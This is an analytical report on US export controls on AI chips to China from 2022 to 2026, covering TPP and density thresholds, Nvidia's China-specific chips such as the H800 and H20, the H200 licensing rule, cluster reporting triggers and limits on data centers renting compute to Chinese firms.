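DeepSeek's success is good evidence that the link threshold failed to keep China from training strong models. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that this success was partly due to failures in how the United States carried out earlier controls, and concludes that controls can at best slow China. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that controls can preserve a performance gap for long. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe.

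Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimate that if the 2022 rule had stayed in force, the best chip available to China in 2025 would have had 1/3.54 of the processing score of Nvidia's best. Even this may overstate the rule's effect, because they counted only chips that Nvidia had made. Nvidia could presumably have sold its newest chip in China with slower links, as it did with the H100.

The threshold also raised costs, but the increase seems modest for a large company. In a later case, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that a cluster of B30As, a reduced version of a newer Nvidia chip, would cost about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same total processing speed and memory bandwidth. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, if enough are for sale.

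DeepSeek could not get enough chips. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that they deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". With eight times as many chips working equally well, the company could have done about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in the same 54 days. No plausible improvement in the H800's links would have helped nearly as much. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

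Other Chinese companies have made similar complaints. IFP wrote in 2025 that Chinese technology companies repeatedly named a shortage of AI chips as their greatest bottleneck. It also estimated that the United States had five times China's AI supercomputing capacity. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, says leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, among others, have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint. Both IFP and Feith favor strict controls, and a company may blame a chip shortage for slow progress that has other causes. DeepSeek's statement about its network is more convincing because it appears in an engineering paper and gives numbers.

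Chinese factories could not fill the gap quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that production capacity at companies like Huawei was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, chips made in 2026 would give the United States 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

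China could still run a few very large projects despite a nationwide chip shortage. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough GPUs, if it concentrates them, to match the largest American training runs, which the paper estimates at about 100,000 GPUs. It also expects a single leading model to need millions by 2030 if current trends continue. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen saw some merit in the argument that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed, but rejected the idea that developers no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips.

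One company's success is limited evidence. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody can measure exactly what it lost by using the reduced chips. Its engineers wrote their own training software and used low-level chip instructions to reduce interference between communication and calculation, which a less skilled team might not manage. Teams that tried and failed would have had little reason to publish. Some people have questioned DeepSeek's figures, although its reported speed, token count and GPU-hours are consistent with one another.

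DeepSeek's experience is also weak evidence about the effect of limiting the number of chips, because the October 2022 rule set no such limit. As long as the H800's links stayed below 600 GB/s, a Chinese company could order as many as it could afford and Nvidia could supply. BIS ended this in October 2023 by restricting the H800.

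## How the limits were redrawn, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the speed of a chip's links to other chips from its export thresholds. Any data center chip with a processing score of 4800 or more now needed a license for China, so slower links no longer kept the A800 and H800 outside the controls. BIS wrote that it had spent the year studying how well the 2022 limits worked, using news reports, public comments and intelligence. It had found that chips outside those limits could train AI models almost as well as restricted ones.

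BIS also put more weight on AI in 2023. Its most concrete evidence in 2022 had concerned supercomputers and nuclear weapons, but it now wrote mainly about large AI models, which it thought China could use to design weapons, speed up military decisions, recognize targets and carry out cyberattacks. One commenter had objected that China's military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do need them. BIS didn't mention AI models in that reply, although they were now its main reason for tightening the rule.

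### A processing limit that works alone

BIS kept the figure of 4800 but rewrote the calculation behind it. It named the score total processing performance (TPP) and gave it a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations. The A100 can perform 156 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its old score. Bit length now meant the length of the longest input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps the running total in 32 bits counts as a 16-bit chip. The 2022 notes had left this case open.

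The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, and the H800, with a TPP of 15,824, both exceed the limit on TPP alone. So does Biren's BR104, which SemiAnalysis had wanted BIS to restrict. The BR104 is half as fast as the BR100 but still has a TPP of 8,192, so it no longer mattered which of its links counted toward the old bandwidth limit.

BIS added another measure, performance density, to prevent workarounds that a limit on TPP alone would have allowed. Nvidia, for example, could have slowed the A100 by 4 percent, to a TPP just under 4800, and sold it with links of any speed.

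### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing dies in square millimeters. BIS said it wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together matched a restricted one.

Suppose a company divided the H100's design into four. Each quarter would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below the 4,800 threshold. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, according to FPSBench's *NVIDIA H100 SXM5 94 GB*, so each quarter would measure about 204 square millimeters. Without a limit on links, a buyer could connect four quarters and get the arithmetic performance of an H100 from the same amount of silicon. But each quarter would still have the same density as the whole H100, 19.4.

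The rule combined the two measures in two tiers. ECCN 3A090.a covers chips with either a TPP of at least 4800, or a TPP of at least 1600 and a density of at least 5.92. ECCN 3A090.b covers weaker chips that BIS thought a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. These have either a TPP of 2400 to 4800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. The table shows which tier, if any, covers a data center chip.

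| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1600 to 2400 | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2400 to 4800 | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

BIS kept its presumption of denial for 3A090.a data center chips bound for China. An exporter of 3A090.b chips could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days while officials decided whether to object. The slowed A100 would have fallen into this tier, because its die of about 826 square millimeters gives it a density of 5.8.

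BIS did not explain the figure of 5.92. It is close to the density of a chip as large as the H100 with a TPP of exactly 4,800 (4,800/814 ≈ 5.90), so BIS may have calculated it from a full-size chip at the old limit.

The density limits make it expensive to build a chip with the permitted performance, because the chip needs a large area of silicon. A data center chip with a TPP just under 2400 stays outside both tiers only if it has at least 750 square millimeters of silicon (2,400/3.2), and one with a TPP just under 4800 needs at least 3,000 square millimeters. A company could reach the larger area by packaging four dies the size of the H100's, but the resulting chip would have less than a third of one H100's TPP. Adding a cheap die made by an older process would not lower the density, because BIS counted only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern processors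 use.

A newer manufacturing process also raises a chip's density by fitting more arithmetic into each square millimeter. Under a fixed density limit, a company designing a chip for China can't use the extra speed, though the chip may consume less power.

The limits still left a gap for small chips. Dividing the H100's design into ten would give chips with a TPP of 1,582 each, below the lowest limit at any density. To match one H100, a buyer would have to connect ten of these chips, with much more communication between them. BIS apparently considered this too impractical to worry about, or the chips too close to ordinary computing to restrict. In reply to a commenter, it said only that the figures "over time may need to be reevaluated".

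### Gaming chips and the RTX 4090

Density limits alone would have covered many graphics cards, which also pack a lot of computing power into a small die. BIS therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers. Exporters of non-data-center chips with a TPP of 4800 or more could use the notification procedure instead of applying for a license. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year but only 200 license applications from the new requirements. It also said the 2022 rule had led to fewer license applications in its first year than the 1,700 BIS had forecast.

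Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs about 330 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 5,285. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090D for China with about 11 percent fewer cores, which lowers its TPP to about 4,707. The 4090D's density is about 7.7, so it would have belonged in 3A090.a if Nvidia had marketed it for data centers.

The 4090D's TPP is only 2 percent below the limit, whereas the A800's link speed was a third below its limit. Nvidia could leave a smaller margin because the new formula left little doubt about how officials would calculate TPP.

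The exemption was less exact. In 2022 Kendler had stressed that the controls rested on a chip's technical parameters, but whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centers depends partly on the company's intentions. A buyer can also put gaming cards in a server regardless of how the manufacturer advertised them. BIS asked the public how to define these chips more precisely.

It also asked whether link speed could return as a reason to exempt a chip. In its example, a product might contain up to 256 AI chips with fast links to one another but no more than 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) to the outside in at least one direction. Each chip would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key stored in tamperproof hardware. Customers could train small and medium-sized models on such a product, but training a large model across several of them would be too slow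 to be practical. Two of these products, each training a copy of a model with 5 billion parameters, would need at least 10 seconds to combine 10 gigabytes of gradients, which eight A100s can do in about 58 milliseconds.

This would have limited link speed much more strictly than the 2022 condition did. The H800 could exchange 400 GB/s with other chips, while each chip in a full set of 256 would have had an average share of 4 MB/s in the restricted direction.

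### The H20

Nvidia found a data center chip that the new limits allowed within a few weeks. On November 9, 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the company already had samples of three chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Patel and his coauthors had thought the October rule closed every conceivable loophole.

The H20 is an H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists it at 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Both figures give a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9, as expected for an H100-sized die with that TPP.

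For a die of that size, 2400 is the highest TPP the rule leaves unrestricted, so Nvidia used almost all the performance it was allowed. The L20 had a tighter limit because it uses the same smaller die as the RTX 4090, about 609 square millimeters. A data center chip with a die that size has to stay below a TPP of about 1950 to avoid both tiers, although Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* describes Nvidia as adjusting the L20 to the 4800 threshold.

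The table compares the H20 with the H100 and the V100 from 2017. The October 2023 limits cover neither the H20 nor the V100. The H100's memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*.

| | V100 | H100 SXM | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dense speed at 16 bits (TOPS) | 125 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 2,000 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 2.5 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Bandwidth to other chips (GB/s) | 300 | 900 | 900 |
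| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 or 32 | 80 | 96 |

BIS had pushed the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best permitted chip, the H20, back almost to the 2017 level. But the H20 had the same link speed as the H100, more than twice the A800's, and its memory was larger and faster than the H100's. In 2022 BIS had deliberately excluded memory traffic from its link-speed condition, and in 2023 it limited neither link nor memory bandwidth.

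The October limits seriously hampered training. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H800. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H20s at the same share of their peak speed, the main stage would have taken about a year instead of 54 days, though the H20's faster links might have shortened that slightly. The H20 was also expensive for its computing power. Wccftech reports a price of around $12,000, or about $5 per unit of TPP, compared with $2 for an A800 at the price Chinese companies reportedly paid in 2023.

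The speed of generating text for a single user depends instead on memory bandwidth. The 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which takes up 20 gigabytes, can generate at most 167 tokens per second on the H100 and 200 on the H20, so the H20 is 19 percent faster. Patel and colleagues put the H20's advantage at more than 20 percent.

The H20 can produce more tokens than the H100 even when each chip serves many users together. Serving more users increases the arithmetic done per reading of the parameters, which would by itself favor the H100. But each chip must also store intermediate results for every token in each conversation and read them again to produce the next token, and users do not share these results. If each conversation takes up 1 gigabyte, the H100 has room for 60 users alongside the 20 gigabytes of parameters, and the H20 has room for 76. Each chip needs about 24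 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so in that time the H100 produces 60 tokens and the H20 produces 76. The arithmetic takes the H20 only about 10 milliseconds at peak speed, so its weak processor does not limit its output.

The H20 does worse when conversations are short. If the stored results take up almost no memory, arithmetic becomes its bottleneck at about 37 users, compared with nearly 300 for the H100. The H20 is also slow to read long prompts, because that work depends mostly on arithmetic. A prompt of 2,000 tokens would take at least 0.27 seconds on the H20 and 0.04 on the H100. The claim that the H20 was faster than the H100 is therefore true of only one stage of running a model, generating the output, though that stage is commercially important. Ning and Wentzlaff's compliant designs were also strong at that stage.

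### Limits on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted memory in December 2024, but the limit did not apply to the H20. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the chip entry as ECCN 3A090.c. HBM is a stack of memory chips, usually placed next to the processor in the same package. BIS wrote that processors cannot reach their full speed unless memory improves along with them, and that HBM is critical for both training and running AI models.

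The limit is 2 GB/s for each square millimeter of the stack or package. For example, a stack of 100 square millimeters that transfers 400 GB/s has a bandwidth density of 4 and needs a license for export to China. BIS measured density because a company could otherwise replace each stack with several smaller ones at little extra cost. It had used the same reasoning for processors a year earlier.

Every HBM stack then in production exceeded BIS's limit, so a manufacturer could not modify a stack slightly and sell it to China. HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter could still go to packaging plants under a license exception if American or allied companies tracked every unit. A difference of more than 1 percent between units sent and units returned was a warning sign that the exporter had to resolve.

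BIS also changed its definition of advanced memory chips for the controls on chip factories. The old definition used the spacing of features on the chip. Manufacturers could stay outside the controls by stacking layers or arranging memory cells more compactly, which increased a chip's capacity without reducing that spacing. The new definition used the area of each cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter.

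The HBM limit applied only to memory sold separately. BIS aimed it at Chinese companies that made their own AI chips with imported HBM. If the memory was already packaged with a processor, the TPP and density limits determined whether the finished chip needed a license. BIS considered those limits sufficient, but they did not cover the H20, whose TPP and density were too low. Chinese internet companies could therefore still import HBM in H20s, even though Chinese chip designers could not import it separately.

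The government ended that arrangement in April 2025 without changing the published thresholds. It told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license for export to China, as did any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. As in August 2022, officials used a commercial product as the benchmark and wrote to the company directly. They also brought back interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, eighteen months after BIS had dropped it from the chip entry.

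The requirement did not stop sales for long. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it of licenses for the H20, and BIS began granting them in August. The license requirement remained, but officials were now willing to approve sales.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls and set a memory bandwidth threshold for complete chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. (DRAM is the ordinary working memory of a computer, and HBM is one form of it.) The 2023 thresholds still determined which chips needed a license.

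The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s are each about three quarters of the limit. The MI325X comes much closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS probably chose the TPP limit of 21,000 so that the MI325X would qualify, much as it had set the 2022 threshold at 4800 so that the A100 would be restricted.

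BIS defined DRAM bandwidth to cover memory both inside and outside the package. Any memory traffic that an exporter leaves out of the chip's interconnect bandwidth must be counted as DRAM bandwidth, so a designer can't keep it out of both figures by moving the memory further from the processor.

Exporters also have to report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, though BIS set no limits on them. The definition of interconnect bandwidth resolves two questions about the earlier bandwidth limit, which BIS had removed more than two years before. It includes connections to the rest of the computer, such as PCI Express, which would have put the A100 at 664 GB/s instead of 600. It excludes traffic between chips in the same package, which would have settled whether Biren's two dies counted separately.

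Another condition does more to discourage companies from designing chips around the thresholds. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the total TPP of the units a company exports to China cannot exceed half the total TPP of those it has shipped to American customers. Nvidia built the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so none of them would have been an obvious candidate. An applicant must also explain any changes to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export.

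The permitted chip, the H200, was nevertheless far better than the H20, with 6.7 times the TPP. It also performs 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, according to Nvidia, while the H20 performs about 1 trillion. The January limits do not measure 64-bit speed separately, although it matters for the nuclear weapons work that BIS cited in 2022.

BIS said only that the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The conditions suggest a return to the older aim of staying some distance ahead, rather than keeping the largest lead possible, as National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had urged in 2022. The TPP limit is about half the TPP of Nvidia's B200, a newer chip, and the sales cap ties what China can buy to what Americans have bought.

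### What each permitted chip kept

Until 2026, the changes followed a fairly regular pattern. Nvidia lowered the chip specifications that BIS measured and kept the others, and officials then restricted those it had kept.

| Limits in force | Nvidia's chip for China | What it kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP and link speed together (October 2022) | A800, H800 | Full TPP | TPP alone enough to require a license (October 2023) |
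| TPP and performance density (October 2023) | H20 | Memory bandwidth and link speed | License requirement for chips matching the H20 on either (April 2025) |

This was a predictable result of limiting only some of the features that make a chip useful. A company designing for the Chinese market had an incentive to improve the unrestricted features as much as it could. Officials could see which omission mattered most once a product existed, but by then customers were buying it. They took seventeen months from the first reports of the H20 to restrict it, even longer than they had taken with the A800.

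Not all of the changes were made to block chips Nvidia had designed for China. BIS introduced performance density before Nvidia had sold a chip that made it necessary, and it limited HBM sold separately in response to Chinese chipmakers. The January 2026 rule made memory bandwidth a formal limit, but set it high enough to allow a better chip than any Nvidia had designed for China.

The rules still do not limit interconnect bandwidth or memory capacity. BIS could add limits on both, but each new limit would cover more ordinary products, as the density limits would have done with gaming cards, and BIS would need more exemptions for them. Requiring that a chip already be on sale in the United States is simpler. It removes much of the incentive to design a special version, whichever specification the company might have chosen to keep.

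### Approvals and later changes in 2026

BIS had expected the January rule to bring in 100 more license applications a year, but the number of chips involved was much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records released by a House committee, covering licenses BIS approved for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show what China received.

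In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first H200s after China approved the imports individually. Each company's American licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. This restriction fits oddly with the January rule, which relaxed the review only for users located in China or Macau.

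BIS made smaller changes to how companies prove that a chip is below the limits. Under a January 2025 rule, it presumes that certain chips from advanced factories belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centers unless the manufacturer or packaging company can show otherwise. This addresses the difficulty TSMC had with Biren, when it had to judge a customer's design for itself. In April 2026, BIS postponed an April 13 deadline in that procedure (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

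In a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. None of the changes listed by the law firm alters the TPP, density or memory limits for a single chip.

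The main purpose of the November rule was to restrict what Chinese companies can do with chips they never import. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as adding considerable scrutiny to sales to data centers abroad that serve other companies. BIS used TPP in a new way for these data centers, adding up the TPP of all the chips in each one that serve Chinese customers.

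## Limits on whole machines and data centers

A limit on single chips cannot stop a buyer from connecting thousands of chips that fall just below it, a problem GAO had warned about in 2000 with clusters of ordinary computers. The October 2022 rule therefore also included a limit on whole machines. US officials wrote several more such limits over the next four years, each with a different way of deciding which chips to count together.

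### The supercomputer definition of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of many chips and computers if the exporter knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that could in theory perform at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second.) BIS was responding to China's rapid progress toward "exascale" machines, which perform at least 10^18 operations per second, ten times the 64-bit limit.

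This control also covered chips that the main chip entry did not restrict, such as the H800. An exporter needed a license if it knew that a customer's H800s would form one machine above the limit. The H100 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,490 H100s reach the 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops. The H800 has almost no 64-bit speed, so only the 32-bit limit of 200 petaflops matters. At 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, it takes almost 3,000 H800s to reach that limit. Nvidia's cut to 64-bit speed therefore roughly doubled the number of chips a customer could put in one machine.

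DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to about 137 petaflops at 32 bits, which is below the limit. The 16,384 chips that its network could in theory connect would have reached more than five times the limit. The supercomputer control may therefore have been one of the unnamed constraints that the company blamed for the size of its cluster.

This calculation depends on what counts as a 32-bit operation. Nvidia's chips have a mode called TF32, which takes in 32-bit numbers but multiplies them at lower precision. The H800 performs about 495 trillion operations per second in this mode. If TF32 counted, DeepSeek's cluster would have had about 1,000 petaflops. BIS wrote "single-precision", which normally means full 32-bit arithmetic, so the lower figure, which excludes TF32, is probably right.

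BIS probably included a volume limit to single out machines whose processors are close together and work on one problem. Without it, the scattered computers of any large company could add up to 100 petaflops. BIS gave the example of racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet that cover 6,400 square feet of floor, which works out to 400 racks.

The volume limit of 41,600 cubic feet made it hard to judge whether a commercial data center was a supercomputer. In a larger building, someone had to decide where to draw the boundary. A cloud company might also have several hundred petaflops in one hall but rent them in small portions to hundreds of customers, and BIS's definition did not make clear whether those servers formed one "system". A supplier delivering a few dozen servers would not necessarily know what was in the surrounding racks.

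The volume in the definition also did not correspond to anything that limits AI training. With eight chips per server and four servers per rack, 1,490 H100s fill about 47 racks, which take up an eighth of that volume. An owner who wanted to stay outside the definition could have put half of the chips in another hall. The distance would have added little delay, because a signal travels through 100 meters of optical fiber in about half a microsecond, while chips need milliseconds to combine their gradients.

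### A reporting trigger for American clusters

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster in the United States, including its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered any group of machines in a single data center that had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI and was connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second. The connection could be indirect, so if one machine was linked to a second and the second to a third, all three belonged to the same cluster.

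The order thus set conditions on both computing speed and link speed, as the October 2022 chip rule had done. But BIS had set its 2022 link condition at the A100's exact speed, while the order's condition was easy to meet. 100 gigabits per second is 12.5 GB/s, a quarter of what each chip in DeepSeek's cluster could send to other servers. The condition mainly excluded ordinary servers on slower networks. Owners also had little reason to slow their networks to avoid the order, since it only required them to file a report, whereas Nvidia stood to lose the Chinese market under the 2022 rule.

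At 16 bits, the H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, so a cluster needed about 101,000 of them to reach the trigger:

10^20 / (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

At full use, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the order's separate threshold for reporting AI models. At a more realistic 40 percent use, it would take 29 days. The order therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month, though no such cluster existed when Biden signed it.

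The order did not adjust for bit length, although BIS had included it in its chip formula a year earlier. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so about 50,500 of them would have reached the threshold. Counting 4-bit operations, about 10,000 of the newer B200s would have reached it. The words "for training AI" somewhat limited the effect of shorter bit lengths, since developers rarely trained with 4-bit numbers, but DeepSeek soon showed that they could do most of the training computation in 8 bits.

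BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 that would have kept the 10^20 figure and raised the networking condition to 300 gigabits per second. BIS never adopted the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

### Adding up TPP

A week before Trump took office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its most ambitious limit on quantities of chips, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country. BIS said that developers need large clusters to train the most advanced models, and that by the end of the decade they planned to build clusters many times larger than any in use. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. When reviewing applications, officials would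 consider how much computing power the applicant wanted, where it was going, and how well the buyer would protect it.

BIS measured that quantity by adding up the TPP of all the chips. Its smallest limit was a license exception that let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That is almost exactly 1,700 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, so BIS seems to have started from a round number of chips. The exception let universities and small companies buy what they needed, but a buyer that set up ten companies could in principle have received 17,000 H100s a year.

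BIS set another level at 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, for certain sales to companies in the United States' closest allies. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside those countries, even by renting out access to them over the internet. If the total exceeded that level, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment.

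Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), if a company needed a license for its chips, their TPP counted against the host country's allocation. BIS could also approve a data center company in advance as a "national validated end user", which gave the company its own allocation in that country, so its purchases no longer counted against the country's. Purchases by companies with the broader "universal" approval did not count against the country's allocation either.

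Because BIS added up the TPP of all the chips counted against an allocation, buyers had less advantage in choosing weaker ones. About three A100s used as much of an allocation as one H100, so a buyer could not get more computing power by choosing the older model. But BIS counted only chips in the strictest tier, 3A090.a, which left out the H20. BIS also did not consider how the chips were connected. A country could put its full allocation of 50,000 H100s in one cluster, which could perform 10^26 operations in about two months at 40 percent use. It could also divide them among hundreds of companies, none of which would have enough chips to train a model of that size.

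BIS never enforced these totals. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the rule, including several of its license exceptions.

### Renting chips abroad

The chip limits did not prevent Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, companies such as Megaspeed International built data centers in Southeast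 Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese technology companies.

BIS had dealt with part of the problem in its January 2026 rule on the H200, which required buyers of approved chips to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). That condition applied to chips going to China, but not to those in Malaysia or Singapore. The House of Representatives also passed a Remote Access Security Act, which still needed Senate and presidential approval, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* noted.

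The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 used summed TPP to limit such rentals. An exporter now needs a license to send restricted chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. The limit applies to all such companies together, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed it.

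Legally, BIS still controls the movement of chips, not their rental. It gave a 90-day grace period, until February 17, 2027, to data centers that already rented more than the limit. They must obtain a license by then or "face future export restrictions". This threat matters mainly to operators that want to buy more American chips. The license requirement also covers later transfers, so an operator cannot buy chips for local customers and then pass them to a data center that serves Chinese customers without a license.

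### How much computing 12 million TPP buys

The limit equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000/15,824) or 2,400 A100s (12,000,000/4,992). Either group performs 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits, or 3 × 10^17 at 40 percent use. To reach 10^26 FLOP would take:

10^26 / (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or 10.6 years

The table converts the limits into H100s and shows how long that many chips would need, at 40 percent use, to perform 10^26 operations.

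| Limit | H100s | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer in China, 100 petaflops at 64 bits (2022) | 1,490 | 5.4 years |
| Executive order's cluster trigger, 10^20 operations per second (2023) | 101,000 | 29 days |
| Diffusion Rule, yearly exception per buyer, 26.9 million TPP (2025) | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Diffusion Rule, advance certification, 253 million TPP (2025) | 16,000 | 6 months |
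| Diffusion Rule, country allocation, 790 million TPP (2025) | 50,000 | 2 months |
| Data centers serving Chinese companies, 12 million TPP (2026) | 760 | 10.6 years |

The newest limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, 1/133 of the executive order's trigger. A developer could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 within that limit. Its training took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which 760 H100s could perform in under five months.

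The limit is tighter for newer chips, because TPP is calculated at whichever bit length gives the highest score. The fastest version of Nvidia's B300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, for a TPP of about 60,000. It takes only 200 of these chips to reach the limit, which is not enough to fill three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At 16 bits, which is more useful for training, the 200 chips together are two thirds as fast as the 760 H100s.

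Johnson reported that BIS wrote the rule would hinder companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.) A customer can rent from several data centers, and a low limit on each forces it to use more. At 12 million TPP per data center, a company would need three to match the total speed of DeepSeek's cluster, and more than 130 to match a cluster of 100,000 H100s. If each customer could use only one data center, a much higher limit would be enough for the rule's purpose.

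### Splitting capacity

BIS anticipated that operators would divide their capacity, so it applied the limit to "linked data centers" as well as to single ones. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An operator with two linked sites that each provide 7 million TPP to Chinese customers is therefore over the limit.

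The law firm advised companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could, for example, serve its Chinese customers from a few unconnected buildings, each below 12 million TPP. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators.

Splitting computing across sites would work much better for running models than for training them. Each site can hold a complete copy of a finished model and answer its own users without communicating with the others. To train one large model across ten sites, a developer has to combine results over long-distance connections. Combining them less often is possible but makes the training somewhat less effective, and connecting the sites might also make them "linked". The definition seems to concern how operators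 network their facilities, and it is less clear how BIS would treat sites connected only by the customer's software.

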